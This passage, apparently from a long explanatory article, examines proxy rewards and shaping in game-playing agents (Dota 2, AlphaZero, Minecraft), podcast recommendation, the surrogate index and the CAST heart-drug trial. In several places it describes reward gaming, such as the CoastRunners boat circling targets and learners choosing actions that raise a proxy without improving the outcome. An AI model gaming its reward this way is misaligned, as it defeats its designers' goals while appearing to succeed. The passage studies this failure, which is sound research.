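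Such failures stayed small partly because the designers knew the game well. The strategy game StarCraft II has a cruder proxy, a built-in score that rises as a player gathers resources and falls as the player loses units and buildings. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the game as a research environment, notes that this score gives much more frequent feedback than the result but only partly tracks winning. In *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), an agent trained on the score sometimes passed up its best chance to attack the enemy base. An agent rewarded only for the result also did poorly against a strong opponent.

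Dota 2 is also a zero-sum game, so the developers could remove rewards that both sides could collect together by subtracting the other team's reward from each team's own. A team that is ahead could still delay the finish to collect even more gold than its opponent, but the shrinking value of gold makes this less attractive, and the team has yet to receive the full reward for winning. The CoastRunners boat, by contrast, had no separate reward for finishing the race. OpenAI's developers also judged progress by games won against a fixed set of older agents, so they could notice when a rising reward did not bring better play. They did not test every part of the design separately, so it is hard to say which features mattered most.

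### How AlphaZero learned from results alone

Two years earlier, DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi without any reward for captured pieces or other signs of progress. Its only reward was the game's result $z$: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

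AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$. Before each move in training, the program ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on moves that the network considered likely or that led to positions with high estimates. The share of simulations that went to each move gave a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Training then minimized

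$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the estimate for every position towards the game's actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search. The third only keeps the network's parameters, $\theta$, small.

The second term supplies much of the signal that a single result lacks. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the simulations find good positions after it, and 600 of the 800 runs go there. The training target for that move is then 75%, whatever the result of the game. Every position therefore has its own targets for which moves to prefer. These targets are only as good as the estimates behind them, but the estimates improve as more games finish.

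Self-play helps in a different way, by giving the learner an equal opponent that improves as it does. A beginner who always faced a champion would lose every game and learn little from the results, much like an all-fail group. In self-play, one side's loss is the other's win. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, then beat the champion program Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

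AlphaZero's kind of search was a poor fit for Dota 2. AlphaZero could simulate moves quickly because it had the exact rules and could see the whole board. A Dota 2 player sees only part of the map and chooses among thousands of possible actions, and the game engine takes milliseconds to compute each step. OpenAI Five learned through self-play without search, so its developers used proxies to give it feedback during the game.

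### What later systems did about shaping

Tencent's researchers also used hand-written rewards for Honor of Kings, a game similar to Dota 2. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers one-against-one play and uses a reward that was inspired by OpenAI Five's and is also zero-sum. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers the full five-against-five game. Its system sorted the rewards into five groups, such as farming, damage and winning, and learned a separate value estimate for each, which improved its play. The system won 40 of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against highly ranked members of the public.

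DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019, got its extra training signal from human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues argue in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that random exploration would almost never find the thousands of correct steps needed to build a new kind of army and use it well. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating people, then trained to win, with an added reward for following strategies sampled from human games and a penalty for straying from the behavior it had learned by imitation. In a smaller test, the full method reached an Elo rating of 1,540, compared with 149 for a version without human data.

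Other systems have also learned complicated games through self-play without search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, which reached the level of human experts at Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see what their opponent's pieces are.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) dropped shaping in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is a strategy game on a grid in which players try to capture each other's base while seeing only the squares near their own territory. An earlier agent by two of the researchers used potential-based shaping and examples of expert play, and reached the top 25 on the public leaderboard. The new agent learned from wins and losses alone, without search or human data.

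At first this did not work on full-sized maps, because an untrained agent almost never reached the enemy base. The researchers started the two bases only 2 to 6 squares apart and moved them further apart whenever the agent could win at least 60% of games against an opponent that moved at random. This made early successes common without adding anything to the reward, so the agent had no proxy to exploit. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. However, its training games were limited to 2,048 turns, making them much shorter than Dota 2 games.

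## Podcasts, job training and heart drugs: proxies for outcomes that take months or years

A game of Dota 2 takes about 45 minutes, so OpenAI's developers soon found out whether a higher shaped reward meant more wins. Other outcomes take months or years. Streaming services, governments and drug regulators often have to act sooner, so they rely on proxies and may not learn for a long time whether those proxies misled them.

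### Predicting two months of listening from the first few days

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people keep returning to. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) count the days on which a user returns to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. They call a show's average across users its stickiness. The middle half of the new shows they studied had a stickiness between 2.6 and 4.6 days.

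If Spotify waited for the full count, every new show would be two months old before the recommender learned anything about it. A faster proxy is whether users come back the next day, but this is a weak predictor of whether they will still be listening a month later.

McDonald and colleagues' model uses each day of listening as it comes in. From older shows, it learns how many users typically return on each day and how strongly early returns go with later ones. It then predicts a new show's stickiness from the days seen so far. A simplified version uses only the average number of return days in the first week, $\bar{x}$, to predict the 59-day average:

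$$\hat{r} = \mu_r + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x) + v/M}\,(\bar{x} - \mu_x)$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_r$ are the averages for older shows, the covariance and variance are taken across shows, $v$ is the variance between listeners of the same show, and $M$ is the number of listeners so far. Suppose older shows average 1 return day in the first week and 3.5 in total, with a covariance of 0.27, a variance of 0.09 and $v = 0.9$. If a new show averages 1.4 days in its first week, the model predicts a total of 4.1 after 10 listeners and 4.7 after 1,000. The model gives less weight to the average from 10 listeners because they may happen to be keen.

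The model also tracks how uncertain each prediction is. To choose a show, the recommender draws a random value from each show's range of plausible stickiness and picks the show with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. It therefore keeps trying shows with little data and gradually stops recommending those that are clearly worse.

Across shows, the first eight days of listening explained half of the variance in stickiness, and the first month explained 95%. McDonald and colleagues then simulated 180 days of recommendations, using real listening records from 200 shows that the model had not seen. A recommender that waited for complete outcomes had none to learn from for the first 60 days. One that learned from next-day returns kept up with the new method for about a month, then settled on a few inferior shows. The new method performed nearly as well as a hypothetical recommender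 that saw all 60 days at once.

Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in a follow-up also called *Impatient Bandits*, report a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of Spotify users. Both versions of the recommender ranked shows by the chance that a user would try the show, multiplied by the expected days of listening if they did. The existing version learned stickiness only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a standard estimate. The new version also learned from incomplete records. It changed the results as follows, measured per recommendation shown:

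| Measure | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Users trying the show | up nearly 30% | down slightly |
| Days of listening over 60 days | up over 50% | up 7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | up over 50% | up over 10% |

Spotify then adopted the method for its podcast recommendations. The live version did not deliberately explore uncertain shows, so these gains came from better predictions alone. The predictions need good historical data. In simulations, the method did about as badly as waiting for the full outcome when it started without data from older shows.

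Spotify's proxy has two advantages that many others lack. Early listening is part of the outcome, and the complete outcome is known after 60 days and can be used to correct any mistake.

### Combining early measures into a surrogate index

Statisticians use the term "surrogate" for an early measure that stands in for a later outcome. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Athey, Chetty and colleagues proposed a way to combine several surrogates into one number. Their method needs two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment that records who received a treatment and what happened to them early on, but has not run long enough to show the final outcome. The second consists of historical records of early measures and final outcomes, which need not include who received the treatment.

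The surrogate index is the expected final outcome $Y$ for a person with early measures $s$ and background characteristics $x$:

$$\mu(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

Researchers estimate this from the historical records, calculate it for everyone in the experiment, and compare the averages of the treated and untreated groups. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of finishing school, and each point in reading with a 1-percentage-point higher chance, the predicted effect on the chance of finishing school is $4 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1 = 4$ percentage points.

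This gives the right answer under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance, once researchers adjust for background characteristics. Random assignment ensures this. Surrogacy means the early measures capture the treatment's whole effect on the final outcome. It would fail if smaller classes also made pupils more confident in ways that test scores missed. Comparability means people with the same early measures and background have the same expected outcome in both datasets.

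Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in the final version of *The Surrogate Index*, tested the method on GAIN, a job-assistance program for welfare recipients in 1980s California. In Riverside, the experiment assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them, using an index estimated from 13,725 people at three other sites. The table compares the index with the simple alternative of assuming that the average effect so far would last, with all effects in percentage points:

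| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index | Standard error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

After six quarters, the simple method's estimate was nearly twice the true effect because the program's benefits later faded. The index's estimate was within 0.3 points of the true effect, seven and a half years before it could be measured directly.

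But a researcher working at the time would not have known that six quarters were enough. After three quarters, the usual 95% confidence interval for the index ran from about 3.4 to 5.0, which excludes the true effect. The interval reflects only sampling noise, not the chance that an assumption is wrong. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies.

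They had the later results, so they could also test the assumptions directly. With three quarters of data, surrogacy failed, because people in the program still did better than others with the same early measures. With six quarters, the remaining difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters, with a difference of 1.1 points between Riverside and the other sites. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so the index's precision came mostly from that assumption.

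Adding more early measures can make surrogacy more plausible, but each one also adds noise. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) used the GAIN data again and found that extra measures improved the estimates with ridge regression, which keeps the weights small, but not with ordinary regression.

An index can also serve as a training target. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to target. A rule trained on an index of 18-month revenue beat the company's existing practice, while rules trained directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat it.

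### The drugs that fixed the heartbeat

After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed these heartbeats to save lives. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that US regulators approved one of these drugs, flecainide, in 1985 for a serious rhythm disorder. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing irregular heartbeats in heart-attack survivors prevented deaths.

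The trial first gave patients the drugs openly to see who responded, according to the registry record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. It then randomly assigned only those who responded to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which they had. In April 1989 the investigators stopped flecainide and a second drug, encainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count, after an average of ten months, as 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo:

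| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Every patient in the table had responded to a drug before random assignment, so a failure to improve the proxy cannot explain the deaths. The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate, including deaths from the rhythm problems they were meant to prevent. A later trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early after more patients died on it.

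### How a good predictor can point the wrong way

In the month the trial stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) requires that, among patients with the same history of the surrogate, the rate of the true outcome be the same with and without the treatment. In its simplest form, with treatment $W$,

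$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S)$$

The surrogacy assumption behind the surrogate index is a version of this condition. Predicting the outcome is not enough to meet it, as an invented example shows. Half of a group of patients have badly damaged hearts and half have mild damage. Irregular heartbeats occur in 80% of the first half and 20% of the second. Without treatment, 10% of the first half die and 2% of the second, and the irregular heartbeats themselves do no harm. A drug then halves the number of patients with irregular heartbeats, but poisons the heart and adds 3 percentage points to everyone's risk of death:

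| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with irregular heartbeats | 50% | 25% |
| Death rate among those with irregular heartbeats | 8.4% | 11.4% |
| Death rate among those without them | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Death rate overall | 6% | 9% |

In records of untreated patients, those with irregular heartbeats die more than twice as often. Someone who used this pattern to predict the drug's effect would expect deaths to fall from 6% to 4.8%, but they rise to 9%. More records of the same kind would only make the wrong prediction more precise, since nobody in them took the drug. Prentice's condition fails in both middle rows, because patients with the same heartbeat die more often if they took the drug. (The real trial did not establish how the drugs killed people.)

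The example combines a harmful side effect with a hidden common cause. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists both among three warning signs proposed by the researcher Tyler VanderWeele. The third is that a treatment may improve the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the outcome only in another.

In cancer research, a proxy can predict patients' outcomes well but be a poor guide to a treatment's effect on those outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses breast-cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Those whose tumours disappear relapse or die at less than half the rate of other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of tumours that disappeared explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death. Survival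 without the disease returning was a much better proxy in trials of drugs for one type of breast cancer, where treatment effects on it explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival.

### What changes when a system trains on the proxy

The heart drugs were a single treatment that happened to affect the proxy and the outcome differently, whereas a learner trained on a proxy tries many actions and keeps those that raise it most. Suppose 990 of 1,000 possible actions raise both the proxy and the outcome by the same 1 or 2 points, while the other 10 raise the proxy by 5 points and do nothing for the outcome. The change in the proxy matches the change in the outcome for 99% of actions, but a learner that looks for the highest proxy will pick one of the 10 that don't improve the outcome.

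Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks as a surrogate for purchases. Clicks may predict purchases well when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait also gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website would help, since an advertisement would then have to raise both measures to look effective.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 experts' experience of experiments at online platforms. In one expert's hypothetical example, activity after 7 days had predicted activity after 60 days in past experiments. A team could then raise the 7-day figure by sending users a notification every seven days, but the figure would no longer predict 60-day activity.

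The experts agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The simplest proxy, an early reading of the long-term measure, was often hard to improve on. Spotify's model also starts from early readings of the long-term measure.

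But the exceptions include changes to content quality, where a system trained on engagement is likely to find easy gains. When Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. After YouTube began ranking "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks but higher than in the comparison group at three months.

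The reassuring record also comes mostly from changes that people designed, and companies tend to stop obviously bad ones early. It is therefore weaker evidence about a system that searches for anything that raises the proxy. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even if a company can run only a few. They also warn that a surrogate learned from one kind of change, such as notifications, may be misleading for another, such as the ranking of posts.

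### Tasks that nobody can replay

Spotify can run long experiments because millions of people discover podcasts at the same time. Many other long tasks allow far fewer attempts. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task suits today's reinforcement learning only if it is both checkable and "grindable", meaning that many copies of a system can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point.

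Coding meets both conditions, because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of the same software. Ordering something from a website is just as easy to check, but a shop will block a thousand agents that all try the same checkout. Patel thinks this and a shortage of good visual training data help explain why AI had progressed more slowly at using computers than at coding. Developers can build copies of popular websites for agents to practice on, and Patel expects rapid progress once AI can build accurate copies itself.

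No such copy exists for building a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun the same election with one decision changed. This rules out GRPO's comparison of several rollouts from the same starting point. It also makes proxies harder to check. A campaign can track its polling every day, but it gets only one election result to compare with the polls.

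AI labs are betting that skills learned on replayable tasks will carry over to tasks that can't be replayed. Patel considers this an open question and argues that AI systems will need to learn from far fewer attempts, including from what happens while people use them.

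## A diamond in Minecraft: milestones set by hand and milestones inferred from results

Researchers can restart a game of Minecraft as often as they like, which they can't do with an election. The player starts in a randomly generated world made of blocks, which they can dig up and turn into tools. Diamonds lie deep underground, and reaching one takes so many steps that the task became a standard test of learning from sparse rewards.

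Most agents that found diamonds learned from a chain of milestones that people had written in advance. Some researchers tried instead to infer the milestones from the results of earlier attempts.

### Twelve items from log to diamond

The MineRL competitions, held from 2019 to 2021, challenged researchers to train an agent that could obtain a diamond. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains the reward. The agent earned points the first time it completed each stage, starting at 1 and doubling from stage to stage, except that the diamond was worth four times the stage before. Two of the stages contain two items each:

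| Item | Usual way to get it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Chop a tree | 1 |
| Planks | Make from logs | 2 |
| Stick | Make from planks | 4 |
| Crafting table | Make from planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Make from planks and sticks at the table | 8 |
| Cobblestone | Dig with a wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| Furnace | Make from cobblestone at the table | 32 |
| Stone pickaxe | Make from cobblestone and sticks at the table | 32 |
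| Iron ore | Dig with a stone pickaxe | 64 |
| Iron ingot | Smelt iron ore in the furnace | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | Make from ingots and sticks at the table | 256 |
| Diamond | Dig with an iron pickaxe | 1,024 |

Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, which is 24,000 actions at 20 per second. Random play often fails at the first item, because breaking a block requires holding a button down without a pause. An agent that pressed the button on 90% of steps would hold it for 100 steps in a row about once in 38,000 tries.

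Milestones let an agent learn the chain one item at a time. Suppose that at each stage an untrained agent has a 1-in-10 chance of getting the next item by luck before the attempt ends. If only the diamond earned a reward, the agent would need that luck for all 12 items, which would happen in one attempt in a trillion. If every item earns a reward, one attempt in ten earns at least one. Once the agent can get a log every time, one attempt in ten also produces planks, and so on up the chain.

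Even so, the chain is long. Danijar Hafner, who led the work on the Dreamer agents described below, told Scientific American that it requires "very deep exploration". Contestants in 2019 could use recordings of human play as well as the milestone rewards, but none of their agents obtained a diamond. *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (2020) therefore left out the diamond and stopped at the iron pickaxe. The time limit added to the difficulty. According to *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022), an attempt ended after 15 minutes, less than an experienced player usually needs.

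### DreamerV3 and one point per item

DreamerV3 was the first system to find diamonds from scratch, without human recordings or a planned series of easier lessons. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) kept the twelve milestones but made each worth 1 point, which the agent could earn only once per attempt.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the agent gained 0.01 points for each heart of health restored and lost 0.01 for each heart lost. The researchers did not check whether this helped. The agent's input also included the largest number of each item it had held so far, which indicated the rewards it had already collected.

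The agent used a discount factor of 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps ahead counted for about 5% of its value and a diamond 24,000 steps ahead for almost nothing. The diamond could therefore influence the agent's choices only when it was close, and at the start of an attempt the agent was in effect working towards a log and some planks.

DreamerV3 learns more from each reward by training a world model, a network that predicts how the game will respond to an action. The model encodes the picture and the inventory as a compact state, then predicts the next state and any reward. DreamerV3 trains its policy on predicted sequences of about 16 steps, and a value function estimates the rewards after that.

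The world model also learns at every step, whether or not the agent earns a reward. Hafner and colleagues removed different learning signals on a set of 14 tasks and found that DreamerV3 relied mostly on reconstructing its observations, and less on predicting rewards and values. Much of its dense training signal therefore came from outside the reward, just as much of AlphaZero's came from search.

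Ten agents trained with DreamerV3's default settings each found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, equivalent to 58 days of continuous play. Training each agent took nine days on one graphics processor. VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from human play and then from rewards, used 720 processors for nine days.

Finding a diamond at some point in training is much easier than finding one reliably. At the end of training, the agents found a diamond in only 0.4% of attempts. Hafner and colleagues also gave the same rewards to three established learning algorithms. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points per attempt, and the others averaged 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1. Some of the others made iron pickaxes, but none found a diamond. The milestone rewards were enough for several algorithms to learn most of the steps, but finding a diamond also required a better algorithm.

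To make the task easier, the researchers let agents craft an item with a single command. They also made blocks break faster than in the normal game, because an agent that picks its actions partly at random is unlikely to hold a button down for hundreds of steps.

They also fixed a fault in the original environment, which ended the attempt as soon as the agent broke diamond ore. Sometimes the diamond went straight into the inventory, but sometimes it fell to the ground, so many successful attempts ended before the agent could pick it up and earn the reward. The researchers found the fault by having people play the game.

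### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

Trial and error can be dangerous for a partly trained physical robot. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore set a version of the diamond task in which their agent, Dreamer 4, learned only from recordings, without playing the game.

The recordings contain 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, labeled with events such as mining a log. From these events the researchers defined 20 small tasks, each with a reward for completing it. Dreamer 4 first learned a world model from the recordings. It then learned to imitate the players on each task and to predict when a reward would arrive. Finally, it practiced the tasks by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

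In the tests, a hand-written list of 25 instructions told the agent what to do next, beginning with 10 logs and ending with diamonds. The milestones thus served as both rewards and instructions. The agent saw only the screen, used a mouse and keyboard, and crafted items through the game's own menus. The table gives the share of 1,000 one-hour attempts in which it obtained each item, before and after the practice inside the world model:

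| Item | Imitation only | With practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Practice made little difference to the early items, which the agent could already get by imitation, but much more difference to the later ones. Still, only about 1 in 40 attempts that produced an iron pickaxe went on to produce a diamond. Dreamer 4's 0.7% is hard to compare with DreamerV3's 0.4% because Dreamer 4 had twice as long per attempt but harder controls.

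### Working out the milestones from the final reward

To write a list of milestones, a designer has to know the game. *RUDDER* (2018) proposed a way to find the important steps from the final rewards of past attempts. The method trains a network to read an attempt step by step and predict its return. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, that step earns the change in the prediction:

$$\hat{r}_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

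Suppose that a diamond is worth 1, nothing else earns a reward, and the network initially predicts a return of 0.2. An invented attempt with four steps might go like this:

| Step | What the agent does | Prediction afterwards | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes an iron pickaxe | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2 | Looks at the sky | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Digs into a flooded cave | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 4 | Finds a diamond | 1.0 | +0.7 |

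The agent learns immediately that the pickaxe helped, that the cave was a mistake and that looking at the sky made no difference. The rewards add up to 0.8, the final reward minus the initial prediction, because the intermediate predictions cancel. Potential-based shaping bonuses cancel in the same way, but they are added to the final reward, while these rewards replace it. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same only if the last prediction matches the actual result.

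This shortens the wait between an action and its reward. One experiment in *RUDDER* delayed the reward by different numbers of steps. RUDDER's learning time rose only from about 3,500 with a delay of 10 steps to 3,900 with a delay of 50. A Monte Carlo method, which judges each action by the total reward that follows, went from about 10,900 to 73,200 over the same range. Q-learning, which passes estimates back from one state to the one before, already needed 66,100 with a delay of 10.

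*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) reviews the methods that followed. One learns a reward for each step directly, by minimizing the squared difference between the actual return $R$ and the sum of the step rewards:

$$\Big( R - \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t, a_t) \Big)^2$$

Another divides the return evenly among all the steps. This can help despite being crude because, over many attempts, an action that occurs mostly in successful ones ends up with a higher average reward. A third fits the return using random selections of steps, which takes less computation.

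All these methods depend on differences between returns. If every attempt so far has returned 0, the network learns to predict 0 everywhere and no step receives any reward. Redistributing the reward can solve credit assignment, but some other method has to produce the first success.

### Finding what successful players have in common

*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) took the first successes from a small number of demonstrations. These were too few to train a network to predict returns, so the paper borrowed a technique that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. The technique lines up several sequences so that matching parts fall in the same column, leaving gaps in the others where one sequence contains something extra.

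Applied to demonstrations, the technique finds events that occur in the same order in most of them. For example, one player might fight a spider and another might stop to build a shelter, but both chop wood, make a pickaxe and dig for stone. The shared events form a profile of a successful attempt. An agent earns rewards as its new attempt matches more of the profile, so the events act as milestones without anyone having to specify them by hand.

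In Minecraft, the method mined a diamond, "though not frequently" (Patil and colleagues). This was an achievement in 2020, a year after every competition entry had failed. But the agents that later made the most progress relied again on lists of milestones written by hand. VPT made diamond pickaxes after 194,000 hours of practice in the game, and DreamerV3 used no demonstrations.

Inferring milestones from results can also reward coincidences. Suppose that players do 40 irrelevant things, each in half of all games. On average, five of these will appear in all of three demonstrations by chance. With ten demonstrations, the average falls to 0.04. Requiring events to occur in the same order removes some coincidences, but not habits that the players share. If they all eat before going underground, eating can look like a step towards the diamond.

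A network that predicts returns can mistake correlation for cause, as doctors did when they saw irregular heartbeats as a cause of death. If successful attempts happened to begin near a village, the prediction might rise whenever the agent approaches one. A correction at the end of each attempt can keep the total reward equal to the original, so the best policy doesn't change. But until the predictions improve, the agent may waste many attempts visiting villages.

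### When the list does not fit the game

A list of milestones written by hand is limited because it usually describes only one route. *SEIHAI* (2021), an entry in the MineRL competition, says, for example, that a player must make a wooden pickaxe before digging cobblestone. Yet when Hafner and colleagues tested a version of VPT that had learned only by imitation, it obtained cobblestone in 6.9% of attempts, and even a little iron, without ever making a wooden pickaxe. Some of these items came from chests, and others from blocks broken by exploding monsters called creepers.

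Such shortcuts make per-item rewards misleading. An agent that finds iron ingots in a chest no longer needs to dig for iron ore or build a furnace. But those two items are worth a combined 96 points under the MineRL schedule, so the agent has a reason to go back for them. A fixed list of instructions like Dreamer 4's can also send the agent to fetch something it no longer needs. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) measures progress towards a diamond with ten milestones and explicitly lets agents complete them out of order.

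A reward for only the first log doesn't encourage the agent to collect the others it needs for planks, sticks and a table, so it has to learn from later rewards that it needs more. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes an alternative that rewards every needed item until the agent has the required amount.

The limit on the amount is essential. If every log earned 1 point, thirteen logs would earn more than all twelve DreamerV3 milestones together. An agent could then do better by chopping trees for the whole attempt, much as the CoastRunners boat kept hitting the same three targets. But to set the limit, the designer has to know how many logs the agent will need, which again depends on the route.

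### The gap before the last milestone

Milestones help only if the agent can get from one to the next by chance, and the last gap in the diamond task is very wide. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) notes that iron is 20 times as common as diamonds, and that people usually make an iron pickaxe, the eleventh of the twelve milestones, in less than 10 minutes. They need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, so roughly the second half of the task has no reward until the diamond itself.

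A designer could fill the gap in rewards with a bonus for going deeper, but depth is only a proxy for progress. An agent could dig straight down and stay there, or fall into lava on the way. Potential-based shaping would keep the bonus from changing the best policy, but the agent would still not know where to look.

The same gap appears in Craftax, a simplified relative of Minecraft that runs much faster and rewards the player for each of a set of achievements. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent trained on the basic version, Craftax-Classic, for 10 billion steps, 100 times as many as DreamerV3 had in Minecraft. It earned almost every achievement in each attempt but found a diamond in only 35% of 10,000 test attempts. The only other achievement it struggled with was eating a plant, which, like finding a diamond, comes at the end of its own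 chain of achievements.

The full version of Craftax adds dungeons inspired by the game NetHack and has a maximum reward of 226. Some of its diamonds are in the Gnomish Mines, where they make up about 0.5% of the blocks. This level starts completely dark, so the agent has to place torches before it can search. In February 2026, *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reported that no trained agent was known to have got beyond the first four levels.

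Better exploration can help without any change to the milestones. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) introduced a training method that gets agents to explore without the usual bonuses for varied or unfamiliar behavior. After a billion steps of Craftax, it was competitive with methods that used such bonuses and beat a standard method that also lacked them.

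General-purpose language models have gone well beyond the diamond in Minecraft. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes four Google agents whose only instruction was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* lists ten milestones leading to a diamond and 14 more leading to the dragon's defeat. The agents divided up the work, kept shared notes and wrote 2,783 programs to control their players. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 605 deaths.

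These agents faced a very different problem from DreamerV3's. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that they played on the Easy setting and received text instead of pictures. Their software library could give them the locations of blocks and creatures, and an add-on planned routes. These tools remove much of the searching that makes diamonds hard to find for an agent that sees only the screen.

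## Mazes and Montezuma's Revenge: managers that reward workers for reaching subgoals

Dreamer 4 found diamonds by following instructions that people had written. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a second learner, the manager, gives the instructions, and the worker earns a reward for following them. The manager's reward still depends on the outcome, so it has to learn which subgoals are worth setting.

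### A maze with managers at every scale

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1993) modelled such a system on the chain of command in a feudal estate. Their learner had to find a goal in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, and put a manager in charge of each area. A manager could order the level below to move to the next area north, south, east or west, or to search the current area for the goal. Only the lowest level moved from square to square.

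Under a rule they called reward hiding, a manager rewards the level below for carrying out an order even if the order was a mistake. It gives no reward for disobedience, even if the result happens to be useful. An invented attempt shows how this creates feedback. The maze has four areas, the learner starts in the south-west, the goal is in the south-east, and time runs out after four orders:

| Order | What happens | Worker's reward | Outcome reward |
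|---|---|---|---|
| Go north | Reaches the north-west area | 1 | 0 |
| Go east | Reaches the north-east area | 1 | 0 |
| Go south | Wanders back to the north-west | 0 | 0 |
| Go east | Reaches the north-east area | 1 | 0 |

With only the outcome reward, a learner would get nothing from this attempt, but the worker gets feedback on four separate orders. Even if going north was a detour, the worker is now better at it. Once an attempt succeeds, the manager has to divide the credit among a few orders instead of hundreds of steps.

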